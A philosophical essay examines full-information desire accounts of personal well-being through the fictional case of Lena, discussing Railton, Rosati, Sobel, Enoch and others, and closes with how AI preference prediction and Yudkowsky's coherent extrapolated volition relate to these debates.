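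The account might still determine more of Lena's good than this suggests, because going and staying are not her only options. Whatever order she heard the facts in, she would presumably prefer going with a flat-share arranged to going and living alone in a damp room. She would also prefer staying and finding a post on another ward to staying until hers closed and then having no job. So the account could still help her plan a move by identifying which versions of each life to avoid. It could also imply that leaving would be better for her if her mother moved to the city too, assuming that she would then want to leave whatever the order of the facts.

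The first problem with this reply is that a single odd order can make the verdict indeterminate. If Lena would want to stay in every order except one, in which some sequence of ten facts happens to leave her longing for the city, then it is indeterminate whether staying is good for her. The theorist could require agreement in most orders instead, but would then have to say how many are enough and why each should count equally, which brings back the trouble with averaging.

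The other problem is that many people will find the indeterminacy hard to accept. Lena may feel sure that one of the two lives would go better for her, even if she can't tell which. A hedonist can agree with her, since the order in which she heard about the lives doesn't change how much enjoyment each contains. A subjectivist has to say either that she is wrong to expect an answer or that the answer depends on something other than her informed wants.

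Lena will probably not notice any indeterminacy, because she actually hears the ten facts in only one order, whoever chooses it, and ends up with a definite desire. If she finishes at 0.32, she will feel that she looked into the matter and found that she wanted to stay. If she had finished at 0.68, she would have felt just as sure that she wanted to go.

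## When the informed self is a stranger to the actual one

Suppose every informed version of Lena wanted the actual Lena to leave for the city, regardless of the form and order of the facts. Lena could still ask why she should care. If becoming informed has given her counterpart different feelings and concerns, the advice comes from someone who may have little in common with Lena and may recommend a life that doesn't appeal to her.

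Railton can't dismiss the question, because he holds that a person's good must be able to engage her. Rosati accepts that requirement and uses it to argue against his account.

### What it takes for a good to engage someone

Railton (1986) wrote in *Facts and Values* that whatever is good in itself for a person must connect with something the person would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive, if rational and aware. Denying this would mean holding an "intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Alienation here is a supposed good's failure to connect with what the person cares about or could come to care about, rather than a feeling.

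*Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins 2019) supports the requirement with the case of Samia, who writes for a newspaper to make a living. She gets no pleasure from writing, sees no value in it, and is left depressed and drained. It is very hard to believe that writing is good for her in itself. Hawkins thinks that theorists of many kinds take such cases seriously. People always welcome pleasure to some degree while they feel it, which may be part of hedonism's appeal. Shelly Kagan is sympathetic to objective lists, but he finds it unappealing to call someone with all the right goods extremely well off if that person is "utterly miserable", so he considers counting only the goods that a person enjoys.

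Sarch (2010) examines and rejects five arguments Rosati has given for the view that a thing can add to a person's well-being only if she is capable of caring about it. An objective-list theorist could easily agree with him, but a subjectivist would find it harder, because the main complaint against objective lists was that they include goods people may not care about. Noggle (1999) says in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* that desire theories attract people partly because they explain why a person's well-being is good for *her*, since getting what she wants matters to her. Full-information accounts keep that advantage only if what a person would want when informed also matters to her as she actually is.

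Railton's version of the requirement needs the words "if he were rational and aware," because without them clear liquids could not be good for Lonnie, who longs for milk. But those words don't limit how much a person may change in becoming aware.

### Rosati: the man who points out his friends' faults

Rosati argues that the change may be too great. Norlin explains her argument with the case of someone who freely points out friends' faults and failures. Call him Victor, and suppose that he lacks empathy. The argument then runs as follows:

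1. Something is good for Victor only if it is able to engage him.
2. On a full-information account, what is good for Victor is what his informed self would want for him.
3. To appreciate Victor's options fully, the informed self has to grasp how his remarks make his friends feel, and for that he needs empathy.
4. A Victor with empathy cares about different things, and so wants different things for the actual Victor.
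5. The actual Victor may be unmoved by those wishes even when he knows about them.

The account could therefore count something as good for Victor even if it doesn't engage him. Norlin compares him to a woman who hates chocolate. She doesn't have to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

Railton can deal with the pie the same way as Griffin's caviar, since the informed self knows that the actual woman will find it horrible. The same answer covers part of Victor's case. If his friends are about to stop inviting him out, and he would miss the company, his informed self would want him to keep quiet. Victor would see why as soon as someone told him.

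But the informed self may also want Victor to stop because the remarks hurt people. Victor doesn't mind hurting them, so this wish connects with nothing he cares about. It may also have little to do with his good, since the people who would benefit are his friends.

A small change to the example removes that doubt. The informed Victor knows what it is like to have close friends and care how they feel, and he wants the actual Victor to have such friendships for his own sake. The actual Victor has heard such friendships described and thinks they sound tiring, so the recommendation still doesn't appeal to him, even though it is now about his own life.

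Railton wants the informed self's knowledge to be vivid as well as complete. Someone who vividly imagines a friend's embarrassment will usually feel some of it himself, which would give the informed Victor a motive the actual Victor lacks. Complete knowledge alone might not give him that motive. A skilled con man can tell exactly how a remark will hurt someone without caring, so an informed Victor whose knowledge wasn't vivid could perhaps know how his friends feel and remain as blunt as ever.

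Norlin calls it an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted for them. Many probably would, since most people who hear that they would want something if they knew more take that as a reason to look into it. But a full-information account is meant to cover everyone, so it would be a poor defense to say that only a few people find their own good intolerably alien.

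### Would she respect the conditions?

In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), Rosati set out a way for someone's good to engage her even when she doesn't recognize it as good. Hawkins explains that it has two parts, which can be put like this:

> Y can be good for a person only if (a) under ideal conditions, she would want her actual self to have Y when she considered her actual situation as someone about to enter it, and (b) under ordinary optimal conditions, she would care about what she would want under those ideal conditions.

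Ideal conditions improve a person's judgment so much that it can't go wrong. Ordinary optimal conditions require only that a person is not asleep, drunk, delusional, in the grip of intense emotion or clinically depressed, and most of us meet them most of the time. Excluding depression matters because a depressed person may care about very little, and may not even care what she would want if she were better informed. It would be strange if that alone stopped things from being good for her.

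Part (a) is close to Railton's definition, and Rosati adds part (b). A person need not find Y attractive, or even realize that she would want Y under ideal conditions, but she must care about what she would want under those conditions. Lonnie has no desire for clear liquids, but he would presumably care what he would want if he knew what was wrong with him.

On an ordinary sober morning, Victor might care what he would want if he knew which friends were about to stop calling, but not what he would want if someone gave him empathy. To him, that could be like asking what he would want if someone gave him a religion, as in Shemmer's case of the informed self who converts. Under part (b), the knowledge would then count as an improvement in Victor's judgment, but the empathy would not. This improves on Railton's definition because the actual person has some say over which changes give her informed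 self authority.

Hawkins doubts that any single set of ideal conditions could satisfy both parts. The conditions would have to lead everyone to want what is really good for them, and everyone who was sober and calm would have to respect those conditions. But people disagree about what would improve their judgment. Hawkins borrows Guy Fletcher's example of Miserable Maud, an ascetic who believes that pleasure comes from the devil. Maud might respect only what she would want after years of prayer, which may never lead her to want a pleasant life. She might have no interest in what she would want under any other conditions. Hawkins adds that many people trust judgments they made with little information and aren't always easy to talk out of it.

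Some of this assumes that a pleasant life would be good for Maud whether or not any version of her would want it, which a subjectivist denies. A subjectivist could let the conditions vary from person to person, so that what is good for Maud depends on what she would want after prayer. But suppose a man respects only what he would want after reading his horoscope. If the conditions vary, his horoscope helps determine what is good for him. If they are the same for everyone and include full information, he doesn't care what he would want under them, so nothing is good for him, not even water. Neither result is believable. Rosati's test works best for people who already respect information, and most people do to some extent.

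### Informed selves who are too far away

Sobel's worry that an informed self might judge her actual self better off dead seems less strange when compared with a more ordinary case. A chess grandmaster who learns that an operation will leave her able to play only draughts might say that she would rather not wake up, yet after the operation she may enjoy draughts very much. The informed Lena might see the actual Lena's evenings with friends the way the grandmaster sees draughts before the operation.

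The informed Lena's view should soften when she imagines being the actual Lena, who likes those evenings, and a theorist can stipulate a tolerant advisor. But suppose the informed self still had a wish like the grandmaster's, and Lena learned that this vastly better informed version of herself wished her dead. Lena would conclude that this person had lost touch with what it is like to enjoy being Lena, not that death was good for her. An enjoyable life isn't worse than no life at all just because better lives are possible. But if the informed self's wishes constitute Lena's good, Lena can't dismiss them as mistaken in this way.

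The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what kind of creature could hold full information. He suspects it would be less like a well-read human than like a god, and he imagines a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world of tiny mirror-like machines with light bouncing between them, but can't explain its appeal because the original Joe lacks the concepts. Galaxy Joe says it is something like happiness and tries comparing it to abstract jazz. Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity".

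That choice is about what is valuable rather than what is good for Joe, but the same thing could happen with advice about how to live. A galaxy-sized Lena might want the actual Lena to spend ten years on something that neither could describe in words the actual Lena understands. Victor at least knows what he is turning down, but Lena couldn't tell whether her advisor had discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

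Few of us could check a proof in particle physics, but we trust physicists because experiments can show that they are wrong, whatever they believe. If informed wants determine what is good for Lena, no experiment could show that her galaxy-sized self wants the wrong thing. The theorist could say that becoming so large is the wrong way to become informed, but he would have to explain why, since a smaller mind would know less.

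### Three complaints about the advisor

Someone who rejects her informed self's advice might mean that she doesn't want what the advisor recommends, that she could never come to want it, or that the advisor isn't her. Critics often don't distinguish these complaints, but a good answer to one may not answer the others.

Not wanting something now is a weak reason to call it alien. Sobel supposes he would like butter pecan ice cream if he tried it. That fact already connects the ice cream with him, even if he doesn't want it now. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes. People in an unfamiliar town ask locals which restaurants are good, and Sobel thinks only a genuinely weird person would refuse to ask because the resulting desires seemed threateningly alien. He is answering Enoch, who thinks subjectivists who share Railton's concern about alienation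 should stick to actual desires.

The ice cream example works because trying butter pecan doesn't change Sobel much. Sobel takes the engagement requirement to be met as long as the actual person's own motives respond when she gets a more accurate picture of her options. An accurate picture of warm friendship might not move Victor at all unless he first acquired empathy. So he can accept everything Sobel says about ice cream and still complain that he couldn't come to want what his advisor recommends.

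Whether he could come to want it depends on how much of him we allow to change. Hawkins imagines an artist, Miserable Martha, who has bouts of serious depression that improve her art. A medication would end the bouts and slightly alter her personality. Her art would be much less good, but she would have healthy relationships, which are impossible for her now, and would succeed at other things. Hawkins supposes that this would be the better life. Even on a good day, Martha might know exactly what that life would be like and still not want to take the medication, because she can't identify with the woman she would become.

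Hawkins thinks the life can still be good for Martha, because a good must engage a person once she has it but need not attract her beforehand. If she has it without knowing, it must be true that she would respond well if she knew. Samia is aware of her writing now and gets nothing from it, so it isn't good for her in itself. Martha would be glad of her relationships once she had them. Hawkins can say something similar about Maria, who would thrive as a writer if she got through the excruciating first years. Those years are not good for Maria in themselves, but carrying on is a good choice because it could lead to a life in which she thrives.

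This makes sense of long apprenticeships. It also exposes a gap in full-information accounts, since someone like Zhuang's David might get exactly what his informed self wanted for him and not be engaged by it. But Hawkins's condition doesn't rule out much on its own. If conditioning made Lena adore long days alone at a screen, that life would engage her once she was living it, as the contented pig's life engages him. Hawkins offers only a necessary condition, so she isn't committed to calling such lives good. We still need a way to tell whether a change leaves a person in touch with her own good or replaces her with someone easier to please.

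The objection that the advisor isn't Lena depends less on personal identity than it may seem to. Lena does well to listen to her doctor, who is a different person. At five, Lena would have given terrible career advice, even though she was the same person. The doctor has authority because her advice tracks Lena's health. A theorist who thinks that informed wants constitute a person's good needs some other way to connect this informed advisor's wishes with Lena's good.

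Beaulieu looks for the connection between the informed self and the actual one in personal ideals. Rosati objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her present motives, so they can't deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be, since her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. Suppose Victor feels nothing when a friend winces but has always wished he were kinder. An informed Victor with empathy is the sort of man he hopes to become, so he has reason to listen to that advisor. This seems right, but it helps only people whose ideals resemble their informed selves. If Victor's ideal is brutal honesty, he will think the same advisor has gone soft.

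Beaulieu also argues that the changes involved in becoming informed are beneficial, so informed judgments keep their authority. But explaining what makes them beneficial without assuming the conclusion is hard. In another of Carlsmith's examples, an altruist learns that reading a certain novel would make him an egoist, although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. He would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. If a change is beneficial whenever the informed self approves of it, the egoist's approval is enough to make this one beneficial. If something else makes a change beneficial, informed wants do not determine a person's good.

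Railton could respond that attention to the advisor is misplaced, because clear liquids are good for Lonnie in virtue of the facts in his reduction basis, and Lonnie-Plus's wish only reflects those facts. Lonnie would then have less reason to complain that his advisor is a stranger. That is a fair answer in his case, since his reduction basis consists mostly of facts about his own stomach, tastes and thirst.

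It works less well for Victor. The facts about Victor include what he would enjoy if he had empathy and what he would enjoy if he had a taste for cruelty. On Railton's definition, what the informed self would want determines which of these facts bear on his good. If the informed Victor has changed character, his new character helps determine which facts about the old Victor matter. Railton's comparison with sweetness illustrates the problem. Cats can't taste sugar, so nobody would ask a cat whether a cake was sweet to people, however much the cat knew about cakes.

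A theorist could limit the basis to dispositions the actual person already has, including dispositions to change. Lena's dread of living alone might fade after a month with flatmates. Victor might begin to care how other people feel if he spent a year looking after a sick brother. If so, he is already disposed to come to want what his informed self wants for him, and the advisor is less of a stranger than he first appeared. This limit does not exclude conditioning, because Lena is also disposed to love the screen after enough conditioning. Rosati's second condition could exclude it, because on an ordinary day Lena would probably care what she would want after a month with flatmates, but not what she would want after conditioning.

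Together these limits keep the informed self close enough to the actual one to answer most of Rosati's argument, at least for people who respect information. But some people with no empathy may have no disposition to develop it. If Victor is one of them, a subjectivist who accepts the limits has to say that close friendship would not be good for him. Heathwood was willing to say much the same about a man who would always be unimpressed by friendship. That conclusion is harder to accept about Victor, because a version of him who knew what both lives were like would choose the one with friends.

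## Enoch's challenge: what justifies idealizing at all

Most objections to full-information accounts find some fault with the informed self, but David Enoch's would apply even to a faultless one. Even if one person could hold all the relevant information, its order and form made no difference to her, and the actual Lena found her entirely congenial, Enoch would ask why a subjectivist should look to the informed Lena's wants rather than the actual Lena's. He grants, for the sake of argument, that informed wants give the right verdict in every case, but he thinks subjectivists still need a reason for using them that they can accept as subjectivists.

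### The watch that makes the time

Enoch (2005) notes in *Why idealize?* that looking at a watch is a sensible way to find out the time, and that charging its battery or cleaning its mechanism makes it more reliable. We do this because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But suppose the watch's reading determined the time. A flat battery would no longer matter, because "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". We would have no reason to improve the watch, or at least not the reason we have now.

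Full-information theorists improve a person's desires before counting them, and Enoch argues that they can't explain why. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. On a full-information account, a person's informed desires constitute her good. They don't merely track it.
2. The natural reason for improving a procedure is that it will then do better at detecting something that doesn't depend on it.
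3. If her informed desires constitute her good, it isn't there independently for them to detect.
4. So a subjectivist can't use the natural reason for informing a person's desires.
5. No other good reason for informing them is compatible with subjectivism.
6. So a subjectivist has no good reason to idealize.

Enoch supports step 5 by elimination. He goes through the other reasons for idealizing that he can find in the literature and challenges subjectivists to produce one he has missed. If he is right, they face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to count actual desires, but he thinks those give hopelessly wrong verdicts. Informed desires give better verdicts, but the only good reasons for using them treat a person's good as something her desires detect.

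Even if Enoch's argument succeeds, informed desires might always match a person's good. Someone who thinks they match because they necessarily track an independent truth has good reason to idealize. The argument is a problem only for people who think the desires explain the good. Joe Carlsmith includes this explanatory claim when he defines such views in *On the limits of idealized values*. On his definition, something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, "and because", she would have certain attitudes towards it after idealization.

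Enoch thinks theories of a person's good, of morality and of reasons for action all fail in the same way if they rest on idealized responses. One of his targets is David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), which begins with a rough version on which values are what we are disposed to value. The less rough version says that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it "under ideal conditions". Lewis knew that he then had to say which conditions are ideal, and he chose accurate and full imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. Enoch asks the prior question of what entitled Lewis to add ideal conditions to the rough version.

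### The other reasons Enoch considers

A subjectivist could say that idealizing is justified because it gives the right answers. As Sobel reports, Enoch replies that many theories could give those answers, so a good theory needs something else in its favor. For example, one theory might be that a person's actual desires determine her good unless they concern petrol, pineapple or high-school sweethearts. It would give the right answers in those cases without explaining them.

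Sobel doubts that subjectivists idealize in order to reach answers they have already settled on. Critics often complain that nobody could know much about what a highly idealized person would want, so the theory would be a poor choice for that purpose. This is a good point about the theory as a whole. But philosophers often introduce the view with examples like the petrol case, and a theorist can see that informing people solves the problem there without knowing what the informed Lena would say about every career.

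Lewis suggested instead that idealizing is justified because it mirrors how people already justify their judgments about value. Someone unsure whether she would be happy in the country might spend a winter there before deciding, and most of us would put more trust in her wish to move after she had done so. Enoch accepts that people do this, but he thinks ordinary thought about value is realist, meaning that people think values exist whether or not anyone responds to them. On his view, the woman spends a winter there because she believes, perhaps falsely, that this will help her detect an independent fact about where she would be better off.

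It is not obvious that people think this way about their own good. A man wondering whether he would like sardines can try one without supposing that sardines have a value independent of anyone's tastes. The evidence is mixed even for morality, where we should most expect to find objectivism. Wagner, Pölzler and Wright (2023) say that in recent studies people's stated views about morality varied and leaned away from objectivism, though people may still be implicitly committed to it.

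The last option is to grant that ordinary thought is realist and propose to revise it. On this view, nothing in the world matches the common idea of value, but an account based on informed desires preserves the most important parts of how people use that idea. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't undermine this reason for idealizing, although he doesn't say that the revisionary theory otherwise succeeds. He therefore concludes that only a revisionary theory is likely to be able to justify its idealization. Sobel points out that this weakens the challenge considerably, because Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their accounts in this spirit. Brandt did so most openly, with his reforming definition of "good".

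The concession may be too generous. If people gathered information to detect independent values, and there are none, a revisionary theorist should say what gathering it is now for. Saying that the practice is familiar and worth keeping doesn't explain its purpose. Checking money needed a new reason in a similar way. People once checked coins because a coin was worth the metal in it. Shops still check banknotes, which are worth what others will accept them for, because nobody accepts forgeries.

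### Sobel: wanting the thing as it is

Sobel tries to supply the missing reason. He agrees that idealizing helps a person learn facts that don't depend on her desires, but these are non-normative facts about what her options are like, such as how it feels to work alone at a screen. That fact is settled before Lena forms any desire about it, and by itself it implies nothing about whether she should go.

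This reply accepts the watch argument's plausible claim that we improve procedures so that they respond better to something independent of them. It rejects Enoch's assumption that the independent thing would have to be the person's good, because a response can be about something independent and still determine a further fact. Suppose a village fair gives a prize for the judge's favorite cake. Her choice determines which cake wins, so she can't choose the wrong one. It still makes sense to have her taste the cakes first, so that she responds to the cakes themselves and not just to their labels.

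Enoch could say that tasting only reveals what the judge was already disposed to like. That may be right, but a subjectivist can accept this, because the taste it reveals is the judge's own and no cake has to be better than the others apart from what she likes.

Sobel then has to explain why desires based on accurate information should have more authority than others. He starts from the idea that getting something benefits a person if she wants *that thing*, so we need to tell when she really wants it and when she only thinks she does. He proposes that she really wants it if accurate and complete information about what it is like would create or sustain the desire. Sobel allows that the woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart does want the marriage, in an ordinary sense. But her desire doesn't respond to what the marriage is actually like, and people often say afterwards that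 they didn't "really" want such a thing.

Informed desires are therefore more fully desires for their objects, which is something they have in common besides giving the right answers. Sobel thinks the charge of being ad hoc would fit a theory that gave authority to the less accurate desires, but not one that prefers the more accurate ones.

The reply explains well why we should discount the woman's wish to marry, but it does less to explain why a desire nobody has should count. The man who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it, mistaken or otherwise. If he tasted it, he would have a desire that was really for pineapple, but a subjectivist still has to say why that merely possible desire bears on his good now. Sobel's remarks about butter pecan ice cream, which he uses against the charge of alienation, are a better answer to this than the point about accuracy, because the man's existing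 tastes connect him with pineapple.

Sobel mentions another possible justification for idealizing, in the spirit of Hume. Reason discovers what is true, and desires can't be true or false, so desires formed with complete and accurate information are as fully influenced by reason as desires can be. A theory could then favor informed desires because they belong to a more rational person. Sobel sets this aside because it doesn't match the idealizations subjectivists have proposed. If every true belief made someone more rational, Lewis should have wanted his idealized person to know everything, but he required only accurate imagination. Hallvard Lillehammer, another critic of idealization, objects that "rational" is a normative word, so a subjectivist who hoped to explain value without normative notions can't use it.

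### Do actual desires have a head start?

Elections seem to support Enoch's challenge, since officials count votes as cast, without adjusting for how people would have voted if they had read the manifestos. If desires determine a person's good as votes determine the winner, we might expect to count the desires she actually has.

Enoch argues that subjectivists start from concerns about actual people. Williams thought that a person's reasons must be able to explain what she does, and Railton thought that her good must engage her. Both concerns seem to be about the person as she is. Enoch infers that if actual desires gave the right verdicts, no subjectivist would idealize. Much of his challenge depends on the starting concerns favoring actual desires, because he allows that if they were neutral between actual and informed desires, better verdicts would be reason enough to prefer informed ones.

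Sobel argues that Enoch misreads both Williams and Railton. Williams required only that reasons be capable of motivating someone who deliberates well, not that they motivate people as they are. He wanted to allow that people can fail to be moved by reasons they have. Railton's concern about alienation doesn't single out actual desires either.

Sobel also uses one of Enoch's footnotes against him. Hubin counts only actual desires for things wanted for their own sake, and Robert Noggle gives more weight to desires a person identifies with. Enoch says that these restrictions need a justification, just as idealizing does. So on his view, subjectivists start from every desire a person has, including a smoker's craving that she hates and wants to be rid of. Sobel finds this strange if the reason for starting from actual desires is to avoid alienation, since the smoker is alienated from her craving.

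This succeeds against Enoch's version of the starting point, but it doesn't show that subjectivists must idealize. Heathwood's defense of actual desires suggests that their verdicts are less implausible than Enoch supposes. Stéphane Lemaire goes further in the abstract of a 2016 article, arguing that subjectivists should count only actual attitudes, although we can still criticize those attitudes. The election is also a poor guide to a person's good. We count votes as cast partly because millions of people have to accept the result and nobody trusts an official to guess what they would have wanted. Those reasons support a fair public procedure but have little to do with what is good for one voter.

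### Why should accuracy matter to a desire?

In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch responds to Sobel's reply. He notes again that philosophers who reduce normative truths to people's responses rarely count all of those responses, and he maintains that they still need to defend privileging some over others.

Someone who agrees with Enoch could ask Sobel why accuracy should matter. A belief is supposed to be true, so an inaccurate one fails by its own standard. Desires don't describe anything, so it's harder to see what standard a misinformed desire fails to meet. Sobel admits that a person can want something despite being badly misinformed about it. If her wanting it is what makes it good for her, a misinformed desire seems to make its object good for her as much as any other desire does.

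Sobel's best answer is that inaccuracy makes it unclear what a desire is for. We can discount the woman's desire to marry without taking a view on what sort of husband she ought to want, because we can see that the marriage doesn't match her picture of it.

But not every mistake creates a mismatch that matters. Lena may wrongly believe that the research building has five floors when it has six. Correcting her would make her desire more accurate but wouldn't otherwise change it. Sobel can call the mistake harmless because her desire would survive the correction. He doesn't have to decide in advance which facts matter, since he can tell from her responses. So accuracy gives subjectivists a reason for idealizing that isn't ad hoc, which is what Enoch said they lacked. It doesn't show that people who count only actual desires are mistaken.

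### Colors and the right light

Derek Parfit, who agreed with Enoch, made a similar argument about reasons. Marko Jurjako explains and answers it in his book *Normative reasons from a naturalistic point of view*. Parfit says that before an important decision, we ought to learn more about the possible outcomes so that we can form better-informed desires. He compares this to a jury, which ought to consider the facts because they give it reasons to believe that the accused is guilty or innocent. Parfit thinks the advice to learn more makes sense only if outcomes have features that give us reasons to want or avoid them, whatever we desire. Subjectivists deny that outcomes have such features.

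Jurjako replies that features of outcomes can give people reasons on a subjectivist view too. The loneliness of the first year can count against Lena's move because it would influence her if she deliberated rationally, so she has good reason to find out about it. Subjectivists can therefore consistently advise her to look into the move. But Jurjako assumes that rational deliberation from the facts is what gives her reasons, which is the claim Enoch wanted defended.

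In *Normative reasons*, Jurjako answers Enoch by arguing that a theory based on people's responses can justify idealizing if it can distinguish appearance from reality. Jurjako draws an analogy with color. Many philosophers think a tomato is red because of the way it looks to people. They can still say that a white shirt under a red lamp only looks red, because its color depends on how it looks to ordinary viewers in ordinary light. So they have a reason to check the shirt's color in ordinary light, even though they think color depends on how things look.

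The analogy also casts doubt on Enoch's claim about ordinary practice. In an example from Jurjako's book, Mary grew up believing that colors are intrinsic features of objects, and Joe grew up believing that they are dispositions to cause experiences in viewers. When Joe asks for the red cup, Mary hands it to him. They would disagree only if someone asked them what color is. Presumably both would also take a shirt to the window before buying it, so that habit can't show that shoppers share Mary's theory. By the same reasoning, the habit of learning about a job before taking it shows at most that people think they could be wrong about what is good for them, not that they are realists about it.

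Subjectivists can point to color as a clear case of a property that depends on responses under favored conditions, but those conditions are normal ones. Blood spread thinly under a microscope looks mostly pale, and nobody concludes from this more detailed view that blood was never red. If a person's good worked like color, we would ask what she wants when she is sober, rested and reasonably well informed, which is closer to Rosati's "ordinary optimal conditions" than to full information. The analogy supports some idealization, but not as much as Railton asked for.

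### Does subjectivism itself call for idealizing?

Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have misunderstood what idealizing is for. He argues that it can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory, and that the central idea of subjectivism requires us to idealize people's favorable attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think. If he is right, Enoch is wrong to treat actual attitudes as the natural starting point, and the usual appeal to full information or full experience is also a mistake.

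Lena's case shows the difference between these roles. She might want to go because of a bad shift, against everything she usually cares about. A theorist could discount that wish because it doesn't express her values, without telling her anything new about the city. That would help show where she already stands, while giving her the facts about rents and loneliness would help show where she would stand if she knew more. A subjectivist might have a good reason to do the first but not the second.

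Any argument from the central idea of subjectivism depends on being able to say what that idea is. Subjectivists say that a person's good must fit her, resonate with her, or not be alien to her, but Peter Königs (2022) argues that no satisfactory statement of this idea exists.

Williams looked for a reason to idealize in the person's own interests. Sobel quotes his view that any rational deliberator has "a general interest in being factually informed". That would be a very good reason for a subjectivist to give because it appeals to something the person already wants. Carlsmith suggests something related in *On the limits of idealized values*, writing that hypothetical versions of you can't tell you what to value "unless you choose to let them".

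But people sometimes prefer not to know, as when a woman refuses a test for an untreatable hereditary disease. If her informed desires have authority only because she wants to be informed, they seem to have none on this subject. Yet if the disease will make stairs impossible for her, that surely bears on whether a top-floor flat would be good for her. Sobel's reason for idealizing covers this case, since her desire for the flat may rest on a false picture of living there, whether or not she wants to correct it.

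### Choosing between accurate presentations

Sobel's reason for idealizing is about accuracy, so it can settle a disagreement between two informed Lenas only if one pictures her options less accurately than the other. But both may picture the two lives accurately and still want different things because they learned the facts in different orders. One then wants the research life as it is and the other wants the nursing life as it is, so Sobel's reason gives the desire to go and the desire to stay the same authority.

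A subjectivist could try to count emphasis as part of accuracy. Perhaps the Lena who wants to stay is dwelling too much on the loneliness. But two maps of a town can both be accurate even if one emphasizes the roads and the other the footpaths, and which is better depends on whether the reader is driving or walking. Similarly, how prominent the loneliness should be in Lena's thinking depends on how much it matters to her good. A hedonist could look for the emphasis that best predicts how much she would enjoy each life. But a subjectivist who appealed to how much the loneliness matters would be treating her good as a fact that the right presentation helps her detect, as an ordinary watch tracks the time.

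The color analogy also doesn't help him choose. Two socks can match under a shop's lights and clash in daylight, and it is enough to say that they match in one light and not in the other. It would be much less helpful to tell Lena that the city is good for her relative to one accurate presentation and bad for her relative to another, since she has to choose where to live.

Letting Lena decide how she should hear the facts does not help much either. As with Brandt's self-treatment, her wish to stay may influence the choice. Her choice also would not make her picture of either life more accurate, so it would need a justification other than Sobel's. Whether an AI should follow her choice anyway, as a matter of fairness or respect, is a separate question.

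A subjectivist who relies on Sobel should therefore count something as good for Lena only if she would want it under every accurate presentation. This restriction follows from the reason for idealizing, though it could look like a retreat if order-dependence were the only reason for it. On this account, informed desires have authority because they respond to what the options are really like. If an equally accurate presentation would reverse Lena's desire, what the options are like doesn't explain why she has that desire rather than the opposite one.

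## Using an AI to predict what the informed self would want

An AI could help Lena in a predicting role, by estimating what she would want if she were informed, or in an informing role, by giving her facts from which she forms her own wants. In the predicting role, it could leave out rents and her mother and tell her only that an informed version of her would take the research post.

Medicine already uses this kind of prediction. When a patient can't decide for herself, doctors often ask a relative to choose as she would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the counterfactual question of what the patient would have decided and the normative claim that this is the right thing to do. An AI could predict her decision well without establishing that it is right to follow it. Doctors also use a separate standard, the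 patient's best interests, which *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes as choosing what best promotes her overall well-being. On a full-information account, the two standards give the same answer, provided that the counterfactual question assumes a fully informed patient.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed having a superintelligent AI predict what a person's informed self would want. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

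The full proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), concerns humanity as a whole. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together, then act where those wishes agreed. The clause about the people we wished we were gives personal ideals a role, as Beaulieu's defense of informed judgments does.

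Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability in what the person would want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. She would readily agree with a short-distance result, but a long-distance one would baffle her, as galaxy Joe's advice does in Carlsmith's example.

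Lena's ten facts are an example of spread. In the contrast model, when every fact has a strength of 0.2, the result depends only on the order of favorable and unfavorable facts. There are 210 ways to order four facts of one kind and six of the other. Lena leans towards staying in 175 of them and towards going in 35. An AI that told her "an informed you would want to stay" would be leaving out the one order in six that leads her towards going.

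Yudkowsky would let our distant selves forbid things more easily than recommend them. If our unimaginably distant selves valued cheesecake for reasons we couldn't follow, that might be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill present lives with them. When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. Such an AI might warn Lena against living alone in a damp room but decline to choose between the careers.

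### Finding out what is good without defining it

In the 2013 LessWrong post that contains the film-times example, crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser adapted the proposal to a single person. They call this version Personal CEV and argue that it can withstand some objections that defeat full-information accounts. Railton was defining what it is for something to be good for a person, so he needs a plausible answer in every case, whereas Personal CEV only has to help an AI find out what is good for the person with reasonable accuracy.

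A roughly correct AI estimate of what the informed self would want is enough only if those wants *track* the person's good, as is also true of an imperfect informed self. If the wants *constitute* the person's good, more computing power won't make the estimate more definite than the wants themselves.

The defense is also awkward for Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of his proposal, pairs it with a theory of what "right" means. On that theory, someone who asks what is right is asking what an idealized version of herself would want. The theory does define rightness by idealized wants, though it is about what is right rather than what is good for one person.

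### A parliament of selves

crazy88 and Muehlhauser suggest running Personal CEV as a parliament, a model they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and following different paths. It gives some of them seats, and they vote and make trades. One Lena might have spent ten years in research, another might have stayed on the ward, and a third might have moved and come back. A member who cares most about her mother could support the city in return for a flat with a spare room.

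They claim that the parliament avoids three of Sobel's four objections. Voting and trading let the AI combine "too many voices" into one result. Each member lives only one life, so nobody has to forget a life and recover it later. That removes the worries that the informed self would judge remembered lives from a changed viewpoint and that the process would drive her mad. They admit that the fourth objection, that an informed self might think her actual self better off dead, probably still applies.

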